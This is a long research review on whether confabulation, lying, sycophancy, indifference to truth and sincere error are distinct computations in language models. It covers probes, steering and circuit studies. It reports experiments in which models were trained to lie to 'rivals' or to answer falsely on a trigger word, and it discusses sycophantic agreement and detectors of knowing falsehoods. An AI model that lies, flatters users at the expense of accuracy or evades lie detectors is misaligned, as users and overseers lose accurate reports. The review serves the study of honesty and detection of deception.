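# Ignorance, lying and indifference to truth as distinct computations in language models

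## Ways a model can come to state the same falsehood

A large language model is a program trained on very large collections of writing to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to answer questions as an assistant. It can give a false answer in more than one way. It may lack the information it needs, it may have the right answer but report a different one, or it may choose its words by a process that doesn't depend on the right answer. Researchers who study the insides of language models want to know whether these are separate computations or the same one, since that affects whether a single detector or repair could work for all of them.

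An example keeps the possibilities apart. Suppose a bridge opened in 1937, and a model writes that it opened in 1931. That could happen in at least five ways:

- (a) The model has no document to consult, and its training left it without the date.
- (b) It has a document that gives 1937, and an instruction to mislead the reader.
- (c) It has the same document, and a user who insists on 1931.
- (d) It has the same document, and a request for a lively brochure in which any date will do.
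- (e) It has a document that wrongly gives 1931, and no other source.

Case (a) is confabulation, (b) is a lie, (c) is sycophancy, (d) is indifference to truth and (e) is a sincere error. Someone who saw only the date could not tell which had occurred.

### Lying and sincere error

Philosophers defined lying with people in mind, and they still disagree about much of the detail. According to Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?*, most accept at least that a liar asserts something he or she disbelieves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the fuller, traditional definition that to lie is to make a statement you believe is false to another person, intending them to believe it is true.

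On the traditional definition, a lie can be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be in the cemetery. The prisoner lied, although what he said was true. Conversely, a man who wrongly says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied if he believes it.

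That man is in the same position as the model in case (e). A sincere error is a false answer that matches what the model has stored or been given. A model whose training texts mostly gave 1931 would make the same sort of mistake from memory, without the document. Like Sartre's prisoner, a model given the faulty document and told to mislead may well lie by writing the correct date, 1937.

Intention is harder to carry over from people to programs. Philosophers dispute whether lying requires an intention to deceive, and it is not obvious what would count as one in a language model. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) leave intent out in *Telling FIBS*, a study of lie detectors that read a model's internal activity. They look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. This report uses "knowing misreport" for that broad class, meaning any answer that contradicts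 what the model demonstrably knows. It uses "lie" only for a knowing misreport that the model makes because of an instruction or a goal to mislead.

A prompt can explicitly tell the model to give a false answer, as in case (b), or give it a goal that may lead it to do so. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) studies both kinds of prompt, including some that cast the model as a salesperson who must sell a product no matter what. An experimenter can add or remove either kind of pressure by editing the prompt, but can't do the same with an intention.

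### Confabulation and indifference to truth

The term "confabulation" comes from neurology. Korsakoff described patients who made false statements they believed were correct, which he called "pseudo-reminiscences". *Confabulations (I)* (Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues, 2011) traces the present name to later writers such as Bonhoeffer and Wernicke. In 1901 Bonhoeffer described a "confabulation of embarrassment", in which the patient appears to make up a memory to cover a gap (*Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*).

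StatPearls, an online medical reference, has an example very close to case (a). A patient is asked who the forty-fourth president of the United States was and gives a wrong answer, when "I don't know" would have been correct. Henry, a patient in *Stranger than Fiction*, sincerely gives two false answers, the second to support the first. He says he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. When someone asks how he came to have four children in that time, he says they are adopted.

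A gap in memory does not seem to be enough to cause confabulation. Lorente-Rovira and colleagues point out that in Korsakoff patients the confabulations tend to fade while the severe amnesia persists. Similarly, a model that lacks the bridge's date could write that it does not know, so its ignorance cannot fully explain why it wrote "1931".

Confabulation in a language model is a fluent, specific answer that the model gives without the knowledge it would need and without intent to deceive. Patients who confabulate believe what they say and sometimes act on it, but the definition for models doesn't require either.

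It also leaves open whether the answer is false. The philosopher Bernecker (2017) argues in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* that a confabulation can be true, although most clinical definitions treat it as a false memory. A patient who has lost access to the facts of his own life might still state his correct age by chance. Bernecker holds that the defect lies in the history of the apparent memory, which does not depend in the right way on anything the patient earlier took in. If he had taken in something different, the apparent memory would not have changed to match. Similarly, a model in case (a) that happened to write 1937 would have confabulated a true date.

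Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005, first published as an essay in 1986) compares the liar with the bullshitter. A liar has to think he knows what is true, because he designs his falsehood around it. The bullshitter doesn't need to think he knows the truth, because "his eye is not on the facts at all". One of Frankfurt's examples is a Fourth of July orator who talks about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator chooses his sentences to make the audience think of him as a patriot, not to deceive them about American history, and some of those sentences may be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing and is objectionable only because of how it was made.

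Case (d) is the closest a language model comes to this. The document gives 1937, but the brochure needs only a date that reads well, so the task gives the model no reason to prefer or avoid 1937. The model in case (b) is trying to mislead, so it has to avoid 1937 and must therefore make some use of it. If the document said 1931 instead, that model would need a new wrong year, but the brochure would be as likely to say 1931 as before.

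An output is therefore indifferent to truth when neither what is true nor what the model takes to be true affected how it was chosen. Frankfurt adds that the bullshitter hides what he is up to, but that condition doesn't apply to models. No fact about the bridge guided the answer in either (a) or (d). Only (d) counts as indifference, because the model had a date there that played no part in choosing the answer, whereas in (a) it had no date to use. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) draws the line elsewhere and treats confident fabrication itself as a "structural indifference" to truth. Whether language models in general produce bullshit in Frankfurt's sense is disputed.

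### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular definition of it as a tendency to give answers that fit the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Case (c) fits that definition exactly, but many other cases called sycophancy do not.

Some sycophantic replies contain no false statement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy, none of which is a factual error: the user signals a belief or preference, the reply moves toward it, and in doing so the reply gives up some independent judgment or needed correction. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a growing distinction between "substantive" sycophancy, where the model's judgment shifts with the user's, and "social" sycophancy, where it need not shift. A model that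 praised the user's question and then answered 1937 would be sycophantic, if at all, only in the social sense.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise with an arithmetic example. The user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model replies that the user is brilliant and that the answer is 5. This reply contains both agreement and praise, but either could occur without the other.

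A model can agree with a false claim without contradicting anything it knows. If case (c) had no document and the model had no date of its own, it might be too accommodating in going along with the user's 1931, but it would not be holding back a better answer. To exclude such cases, Vennemeyer and colleagues analyze only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody is pressing it. Sycophantic agreement on those questions is a knowing misreport, but without the check it could be simple ignorance.

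The check also leaves open how the model arrived at the user's date. It might have 1937 available and then give the user's date instead, or it might copy the user's date without using the document, which would bring case (c) close to case (d). Both count as "sycophancy", because the term describes how the answer relates to the user.

### How the usual labels cut across the cases

Most people call a model's false statements "hallucinations", but the word has no settled meaning. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, such as a reply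 of "I don't know", but only four said their own work had done so.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses "hallucination" for "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". Its examples resemble case (a). In one, three popular models answered a question about the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. Read literally, though, the definition covers all five ways of arriving at 1931, including (e), where a faulty document leads the model to a confident and plausible falsehood.

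*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it has been given, whatever the facts are. In one hypothetical case, a model whose training ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the most recent Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer was false, but it was not a hallucination because it matched the training data. In another, a document places the 2024 Games in Cape Town. A model that is asked where the Games took place according to the document and answers Paris has hallucinated, even though the Games did take place in Paris. By this definition, (a) is a hallucination and (e) is not. The brochure in (d) is also a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

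Kim and colleagues try to define the terms for a model's errors more clearly with a test. They repeat a question with different wording, instructions and settings for how the model picks its words, without adding information. If the model ever answers correctly, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", which people answer with "two" although they know it was Noah. If the model never answers correctly and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation.

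This improves on a single error rate, but it sorts by behavior, which does not quite match the distinctions between the bridge cases. A model that keeps consulting the faulty document in (e) will write 1931 however the question is phrased, so the test would classify its answer as a confabulation, just as it would for a model that made the date up.

Other labels group the cases differently. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) counts hallucination as a form of bullshit, which puts (a) with (d). *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists both fabrication and sycophancy under "behavioral deception", which puts (a) with (c). *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) adopts an earlier rule that an answer is a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one. That rule excludes (a) and (e), but if knowing the correct answer were sufficient, a model that caved in to a user would also be lying. Huan and colleagues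 complain that most earlier work on lying in language models conflated hallucination with intentional deception. An experiment on "hallucination" or "deception" may therefore concern almost any of the five cases, and readers have to check the prompts to find out which.

### What counts as internal knowledge

Several of these definitions turn on what the model knows, and it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes anything. Hollinsworth and colleagues get by with a working test. They credit a model with believing a statement when any one of three things holds:

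- The text in front of the model contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the result of a search.
- The model makes the statement with high probability once the experimenter removes some pressure to deny it and changes as little else as possible.
- The model did well in a course of training that it could not have done well in without absorbing the statement.

The document settles the answer at once as 1937 in cases (b), (c) and (d), but as 1931 in (e), so the answer in (e) is wrong and sincere. None of the three conditions holds in (a).

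Researchers differ on how often a model must answer correctly before they count it as knowing the answer. Kim and colleagues call knowledge "accessible" if at least one of 30 rephrasings of a question brings out the right answer. The median question that met this low bar was answered correctly on only 17% of the rephrasings by a Gemma model and 13% by a Llama model. Getting a date right once in eight attempts is weak evidence that a model was lying the other times. More rephrasings can also move a question from the confabulation group to the accessible group but never back, so the count of confabulations is at best an upper limit on what the model doesn't know.

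A stricter standard, which suits the purpose better, counts an answer as internal knowledge only if the model gives it reliably when asked neutrally, or if an experimenter can show that it is stored in the model or present in its context. An experimenter can then check whether a statement contradicts what the model knows. This standard does not settle whether models have beliefs in the sense that people do, and there are doubts about how well any such test measures belief.

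The document in (d) gives 1937 and the brochure gives 1931, so under a strict reading of the definition the answer is a knowing misreport, as it is in (b). But the check is limited, because a contradiction with internal knowledge shows only that the right answer was available. To find out why the model wrote something else, researchers have to look at the computation.

### What researchers measure inside a model

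A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Huan and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next as a simple sum:

*new list = old list + attention output + MLP output*

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the numbers the token already has. After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. Whatever determines whether the model writes 1931 or 1937 must show up in them before it writes the date.

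Attention consists of many small components called heads, which move information from earlier words to the current one. A head might, for example, carry the year from the document to the place where the answer begins. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the fairly small model Huan and colleagues mostly worked on, has 1,024 heads.

A property such as "this reply agrees with a false claim" seldom sits in a single number. Researchers look for a direction instead, a pattern across many activations that they treat as a line in space. The method that Vennemeyer and colleagues use is easy to describe. They collect activations from replies that show the behavior and from replies that do not, average each group, and subtract:

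*direction = average with the behavior − average without it*

Researchers score a new reply by measuring how far its activations lie along that line. A probe, which does a similar job, is a simple classifier trained on labeled examples to detect a property from the activations. The most familiar version, the linear probe, uses activations from one layer at one token.

The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen reply that has the property than to a randomly chosen reply that lacks it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high value means that the detector ranks replies well, but it doesn't determine what score should count as an alarm.

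Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain the information. The model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene while the model is running. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations, or subtract it, and check whether the output changes. Huan and colleagues also switch off components by setting their output to zero.

Activation patching is more selective, because it copies activations from one run into another. In the bridge example, the model answers 1937 when given the document and a plain question, and 1931 when instructed to mislead. An experimenter can repeat the misleading run but overwrite the output of one attention head with what that head produced in the honest run. If the answer goes back to 1937, the lie depended on what that head was doing. If it stays at 1931, the head may have no part in the lie, or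 other heads may be able to produce the lie without it.

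## What would make these distinct computations, and why one honesty mechanism would be surprising

A model that gives the bridge's date honestly has to do roughly three things. It retrieves a date from its training or from a document in its prompt. It computes a truth signal, meaning that its activations differ depending on whether a candidate such as 1931 matches the retrieved date. Then it selects an answer to report. A fault at any of these steps could produce a false answer, and false answers caused by different faults come from different computations, even if they give the same year.

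Nothing in the design of real models marks where retrieval ends and the choice of words begins, and a model could skip the middle step by copying a date straight from the document. Still, other researchers divide the process in similar places. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) splits a model's honesty into self-knowledge (knowing the limits of what it knows) and self-expression. There is also some evidence from inside models that knowing and reporting can lie along different directions. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites a finding by Galeone and colleagues that the direction for recognizing a subject was at right angles to the direction for refusing questions about it.

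Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the gap between knowing and reporting formally. Suppose a question asks for the value of *Y*. The answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if, given what the agent has observed,

*P(Y = y) ≥ P(Y = y′) for every possible answer y′*

where *P* is the probability that the agent itself assigns. An honest answer, in other words, is the agent's best guess. The model in case (e), which has only the faulty document, is honest without being truthful.

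The definition oddly allows a guess to count as honest in case (a), where the model doesn't know the date. The model might spread its probability over fifty years, with 1931 slightly ahead at 3%. Writing "1931" would then be honest, although a reader would assume the model knew the date. A mechanism that made a model always report its best guess would therefore stop it from lying but not from confabulating.

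### Where each case goes wrong

In (a), confabulation, the retrieval step returns nothing usable, so the model reports 1931 with nothing to check it against. The model may still carry a signal that the subject is unfamiliar, but that signal doesn't indicate that 1931 is false.

In (e), sincere error, retrieval returns the wrong date and everything afterward works as it should.

In (b), the lie, the model retrieves 1937 and represents 1931 as false, and then an override changes the answer it would otherwise give.

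Case (c), sycophancy, also involves an override if the model has the right answer available. But the user has already supplied a wrong date, so the model doesn't have to find one. It only has to give the user's claim more weight than the document.

In (d), which is indifference, retrieval and the truth signal may both work, but the process that picks the words uses neither. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example that nobody would call a lie. If a prompt says that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model will repeat that figure correctly when asked, but when it has to produce a toss, the probabilities it gives to "heads" and "tails" do not match the figure.

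### What an experimenter should find in each case

These differences lead to predictions. The table assumes that the model in (c) has read the document and has 1937 available.

| Case | Can a probe read 1937 from the activations? | Is a truth signal present? | Does the reported date change when the document's date changes? | Does altering the truth signal alter the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
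| (a) Confabulation | No | No, or only a sign of uncertainty | There is no document to change | No, since no signal favors a date |
| (b) Lie | Yes | Yes, marking 1931 as false | Yes, in reverse: the model avoids whatever date the document gives | Yes, in reverse |
| (c) Sycophancy | Yes | Yes, marking 1931 as false | Mostly not: the report follows the user | Perhaps, if a stronger signal can outweigh the user |
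| (d) Indifference | Probably, since the document is in the prompt | Possibly | No | No |
| (e) Sincere error | No | Yes, but marking 1931 as true | Yes, directly | Yes, directly |

An honest answer would look like (e), except that a probe could read the right date.

The contrast between (b) and (d) is Frankfurt's distinction between the liar and the bullshitter. *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) calls the bullshitter's attitude "alethic indifference", meaning indifference to truth. In an experiment, a liar's report should depend inversely on the truth, while an indifferent report should not depend on it.

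If the experimenter changes the date in the document from 1937 to 1940, a lying model can keep writing 1931, which is still false, and so look indifferent to the truth. To tell lying from indifference, the experimenter has to change the date to 1931, the answer the model was going to give, or ask a question with only two possible answers.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a question with two possible answers. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Training rewarded the model for telling allies the truth and telling rivals the opposite. A Gemma model with 9 billion parameters learned this completely. It gave rivals the wrong bit every time, so anyone who knew the rule could have recovered the secret by flipping its answers to them.

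Two other models, one from the Llama family and one from Mistral, learned a simpler policy of giving every rival the same bit, whatever the secret was, although they told allies the truth every time. Their answers to rivals were false 46.5% and 53.5% of the time, about what a fixed answer will score when the secret is 0 on half the trials. Someone who only counted false answers could have mistaken this for lying about half the time. A probe could read the secret bit perfectly from all three models, so decoding the right answer could not have separated the liar from the other two.

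Changing the document does not separate (c) from (d) as cleanly, because the report may stay the same in both cases. The experimenter should therefore change the user's date as well. A sycophantic report will follow the user's date, but a brochure written without one has none to follow. Comparing probabilities as well as final answers would also help. If the document influences the report in (c) but the user's date outweighs it, 1931 should be more likely when the document agrees with the user than when it disagrees. In (d), the document's date should not affect that probability.

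The strangest prediction is in the last column. If an experimenter could flip the truth signal in (b), so that 1931 registered as true and 1937 as false, a model trying to mislead would write 1937 and so tell the truth by mistake, as Sartre's prisoner did.

### Why a disagreement with a probe does not prove a lie

By 2023, researchers had found that a probe on a model's activations could judge statements slightly more accurately than the model's own answers did, and some described the models as lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) asked whether anything else could explain the gap. In their opening example, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, while a probe gives "yes" a 10% chance of being correct.

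Liu and colleagues tested two models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions from web searches, SciQ has science exam questions, and CREAK has true and false claims written by paid crowdworkers. For each question they compared the probability that the model gave to the right answer with the probability that the probe gave to it, and they sorted the disagreements into three classes:

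- "Deception", in their own quotation marks, where the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong.
- Confabulation, where the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- Heterogeneity, where the probe does better on some questions and the model on others.

Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. Only CREAK produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors on it. GPT-J's own answers on CREAK were right 50.4% of the time, which is about chance, while the probe was right 71.0% of the time. Liu and colleagues thought better prompts would probably have changed the results substantially, which suggests that the model had not been answering the question properly.

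Much of the probes' advantage came from calibration, meaning their confidence matched how often they were right. The probes were also trained on many labeled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe on SciQ and CREAK, though not on BoolQ. In four of six comparisons, a weighted average of probe and model did better than either alone. On SciQ, GPT-J scored 84.1%, its probe 88.6% and the two together 90.5%. The gain from combining them would be hard to explain if the probe read what the model really believed and the model's answers concealed it.

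In a footnote, they call this sort of disagreement necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. Nobody had instructed these models to mislead or given them a goal that called for it, so even the confident contradictions do not meet the definition of a lie. That distinction still holds, although the models are very old and small by present standards and the proportions in each class are probably a poor guide to current models.

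A probe can mislead in the opposite direction too. Jayabahu fitted one kind of probe only on conversations with allies, where the true bit and the bit the model is supposed to report are always the same. Nothing in those examples could determine which of the two the probe had learned to read. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC as a truth detector on the fully deceptive Gemma model was 0.006, far below chance. That looks as if the model had lost or hidden the truth. But in a two-answer game a probe that reads the *prescribed* answer will rank the true one exactly backward:

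*AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth*

A second probe, fitted on allies and rivals together, scored a perfect 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that they still contained the bit. Because this probe had more examples, including labeled lies, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two meanings.

The probe's success doesn't show that the model used the bit, because the prompt states the bit and the probe might be reading a leftover copy. Jayabahu made a Gemma model work the bit out by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe then stayed at chance through layer 16, though it could read a stated bit by layer 4, so the model was evidently computing something in between. But no model learned to deceive reliably in this harder version.

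The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, that an internal state should count as belief-like only if, among other things, the model uses it to determine its output. They suggest testing this by altering the state, as the last column of the table requires. Jayabahu's steering results show that a readable signal can give little control over the output. Adding the perfect probe's direction to the deceptive Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Stronger steering had more effect on a Qwen model, but it was the same on every trial, so it could have favored the answer "1" regardless of the truth.

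### The argument against a single mechanism

A single honesty mechanism would be one component or direction whose state determines whether any kind of output is honest. The main reason to doubt that one exists is that different cases require different information, so it is hard to see what a component governing all of them would track. To lie about a date, a model needs the true date and a reason to mislead. To be sycophantic, it needs the user's date. When writing a brochure, it needs only a date that reads well, and it can confabulate a date whenever it is asked for one.

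A stronger truth signal would push them in different directions. In (c), it might lead the model to favor the document over the user. In (b), it would help the model lie, since Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model trying to deceive also does better with more true beliefs.

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tried to show directly that lying and ignorance look different inside a model, even when the answers are the same. Nyoma trained one copy of GPT-2, a small early model, to answer correctly by default and wrongly when a trigger word appeared. Another copy learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma then measured how much of each copy's activity lay outside its eight strongest patterns, and found 2.1 to 2.3 times as much in the copy that had also learned the correct answers.

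The design is good, but the result is weak evidence. It rests on 20 test facts, and the trigger word makes the prompts longer, which by itself raises the measure. Nyoma later matched the lengths in a test on another model, but that test compared lies with honest answers, not with ignorant ones. In the smallest modern model Nyoma tried, ordinary hallucinations also raised the measure.

The cases also arise under different training pressures. Hu and colleagues note that tests reward confabulation whenever they mark answers only as right or wrong. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a mark on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Lying requires some reward for misleading, such as the 1.5 points that Jayabahu's main training scheme gave for each false answer to a rival. A sincere error can arise from a faulty source without any reward.

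Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent is trained on feedback from an evaluator whose mistakes it can learn to predict, every optimal agent will say what the evaluator believes rather than what the agent itself believes. When the evaluator is the user, such an agent would behave much like a sycophant. Training may produce such an agent even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, provided the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere. The proof assumes an ideally capable agent, so it identifies an incentive but doesn't establish that any existing model behaves this way.

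Real models show signs of this pressure. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false statement, then used them to detect sycophantic lies, where a model gives up its own answer for the user's. The AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.62 after post-training, and from 0.74 to 0.59 in an 8-billion-parameter version. The effect of post-training on sycophancy does not seem to extend equally to every kind of falsehood.

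The difference in remedies is clearest between ignorance and the other causes of false statements. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three models each trivia question six times. They counted an answer as known if the model was right all six times, and as unknown if it was never right. Then they changed the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or a few wrong answers to other questions, and collected the known questions that the model now got wrong. Telling the model to be factual and precise corrected 9% to 51% of these errors, depending on the model and the setting. It corrected only about 1% to 3% of the errors on unknown questions, and the researchers attributed even those to misclassified questions.

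In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with steering. Pushing activations toward those of correct answers repaired roughly 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model knew the answer to, and 5% to 7% of the others. Neither method works very well, but the gap is what one would expect, because removing an override can only uncover an answer the model already has. When the model lacks the fact, it needs a source to consult or should decline to answer.

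These experiments make only one of the distinctions in the table. Nobody asked the models to lie, and no user pushed them toward a wrong answer, so their errors on questions they knew the answers to are not clearly (b), (c) or (d). The argument as a whole shows that a single mechanism would be surprising, but the cases could still share important parts, because training can reuse components across tasks.

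### What the cases might have in common

One possibility is that a model uses a shared mechanism to detect errors before it chooses its words. A model that can tell true from false claims about bridges would benefit from using the same signal for every other subject, whether the task calls for honesty or deceit. Herrmann and Levinstein call this property "uniformity" and expect real models to have it in part.

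Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other kinds of truth nearly failed on sycophantic lies in the post-trained 70-billion-parameter model, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all kinds at once did well on all of them, so there is a common direction. But steering the smaller Llama model along such a direction made it slightly worse at preferring right answers to wrong ones, while steering along most of the narrower directions helped a little. They suggest that the common direction may be a blend of narrower ones, useful for monitoring a model but not for changing what it does. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) makes the stronger claim that sycophancy and lying share a circuit.

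The cases might instead converge later in the computation, on a general tendency to comply. The model gives a date in (a), a false date in (b), agreement with the user in (c) and lively brochure text in (d), each time supplying what the prompt seems to call for. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that always gives the answer its evaluator would mark as correct. Such an agent could guess on one occasion and flatter on another without having two separate faults.

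Some evidence suggests that different prompts can cause errors through the same mechanism. In *HACK*, the prompts that caused errors on questions the model could otherwise answer correctly ranged from a plain request for accuracy to a story about a student who only needs to pass a test. Different prompts made the same model fail on largely different questions. Yet a probe trained to detect errors from one type of prompt performed almost as well on the others, within five percentage points, and Simhi and colleagues conclude that the underlying mechanism is similar. That mechanism might be compliance, but the probe could equally have detected something like hesitation.

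A general character trait is harder to rule out. Post-training gives an assistant a fairly steady manner, and part of that might be how much weight it gives to accuracy. Giving accuracy little weight would produce more of (a), (b), (c) and (d) together. But behaviors that rise and fall together need not share a mechanism. Lack of sleep makes people worse at both driving and arithmetic, which doesn't show that the same part of the brain does both. Similarly, Hu and colleagues propose treating hallucination and sycophancy as forms of miscalibration, with the sycophantic model placing too much confidence in the user, but they describe their framework as "diagnostic rather than causal", so it is compatible with one mechanism or several.

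### Four rival hypotheses

That leaves four hypotheses, which make different predictions about what carries over from one case to another.

- There is one mechanism. A single component or direction governs honesty in (a) to (d), and an intervention that stops lying should also reduce confabulation, sycophancy and indifference.
- There is a shared detector with separate overrides. A probe trained on lies should recognize sycophantic answers, and perhaps confabulated ones, but disabling the override behind lies should leave sycophancy as it was.
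- There is a shared compliance step. Disabling it should reduce lies, sycophantic answers and unsupported guesses together, even if no truth probe carries over from one to another.
- The mechanisms are fully separate. Neither probes nor interventions should carry over, once the experimenter has removed similarities in the wording of the prompts.

Even if there were one honesty mechanism, successfully repairing it would have different effects in different cases. The model could answer 1937 again in (b), (c) and (d), but in (a) the best it could do is say "I don't know". The repair should change nothing in (e), because the model is already reporting what it has.

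The hypotheses could also hold for only some pairs of cases, or only in some models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions had a more unified representation in Gemma-3-12B and more distinct ones in Llama-3.1-8B, so even a single row of the table may not correspond to a single computation in every model.

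## Answering without knowledge

When a model makes up a date for an obscure bridge, it has failed both to recall the date and to write "I don't know." Researchers have traced both failures inside models, starting from what happens when recall succeeds.

### How a model recalls a fact

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes successful recall in three steps, taken from a 2023 study by Geva and colleagues. Its example is the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of".

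1. In the early layers, the model enriches its activations at the name, so that they come to carry many facts about Obama.
2. In the middle layers, attention heads move that information to the last word of the prompt, where the answer will begin.
3. In the upper layers, the model extracts the attribute that the prompt asks for, and "Honolulu" becomes the likeliest next word.

A model runs every layer on every prompt. Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model with no information about her might answer "Portland". The early layers retrieve nothing about her, but attention still moves something to the last word, and the upper layers still produce a city.

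Cheang and colleagues measured what happens during errors of this kind in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers, the activations at the name were about 5% smaller than for correct answers, and attention carried less information from the name to the last word. The activations at the last word also stayed more similar across prompts. By layer 25, their average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was about 0.5, compared with 0.2 for correct answers. Those prompts share mostly their wording, so the model has little information beyond the fact that the sentence needs a city. It spreads its probability over many candidates and outputs one.

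### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model could avoid such guesses if it had some sign that a name was unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one in Gemma 2, a family of small Google models. They asked models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They excluded subjects that fit neither category.

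They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They scored each direction by how well it separated the two groups:

*separation = share of unknown subjects that activate it − share of known subjects that activate it*

The best directions were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of subject. One was active on the invented names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine", the second presented as a Beatles song. Another, scored the opposite way, was active on the real names, "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine".

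Steering showed that these directions affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the direction for unknown subjects, the 2-billion-parameter assistant refused nearly every question about unknown subjects and also refused to answer about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the direction for known subjects, the assistant invented facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously refused to discuss. On average, though, this reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in the larger model.

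Part of the mechanism is in the middle step of recall, where attention heads move a subject's attributes from its name to the position where the answer begins. Turning up the direction for unknown subjects made later attention heads attend less to the name, so they moved fewer attributes. The directions came from the base model, before any training as an assistant, so post-training apparently reused an existing signal for a new purpose.

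In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) mapped a fuller circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model's MLPs with a more readable network of "features", each representing a recognizable concept, and traced how the features influenced one another. They asked the model what sport Michael Batkin plays, and the name was unfamiliar to the model. Features for sport pushed toward naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them, and the model produced an apology instead.

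The format of a conversation with an assistant activated those "can't answer" features by default, and an unfamiliar name activated them further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed them, and the model answered "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

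The same circuit suggests how a model can come to give a wrong answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the features for known people and answers were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. The circuit had responded to how familiar Karpathy was, but the question required a particular fact about him. By the same logic, a model could be more likely to invent an opening date for a famous bridge than for one it had never encountered.

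Lindsey and colleagues reported that they had to intervene very strongly to get interesting effects, and that turning on the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Whether refusal is the default

Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies. Research from 2026 supports a familiarity signal better than the idea that refusal is the default.

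Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that left out the information needed. Before the model wrote anything, they compared its scores for possible first words:

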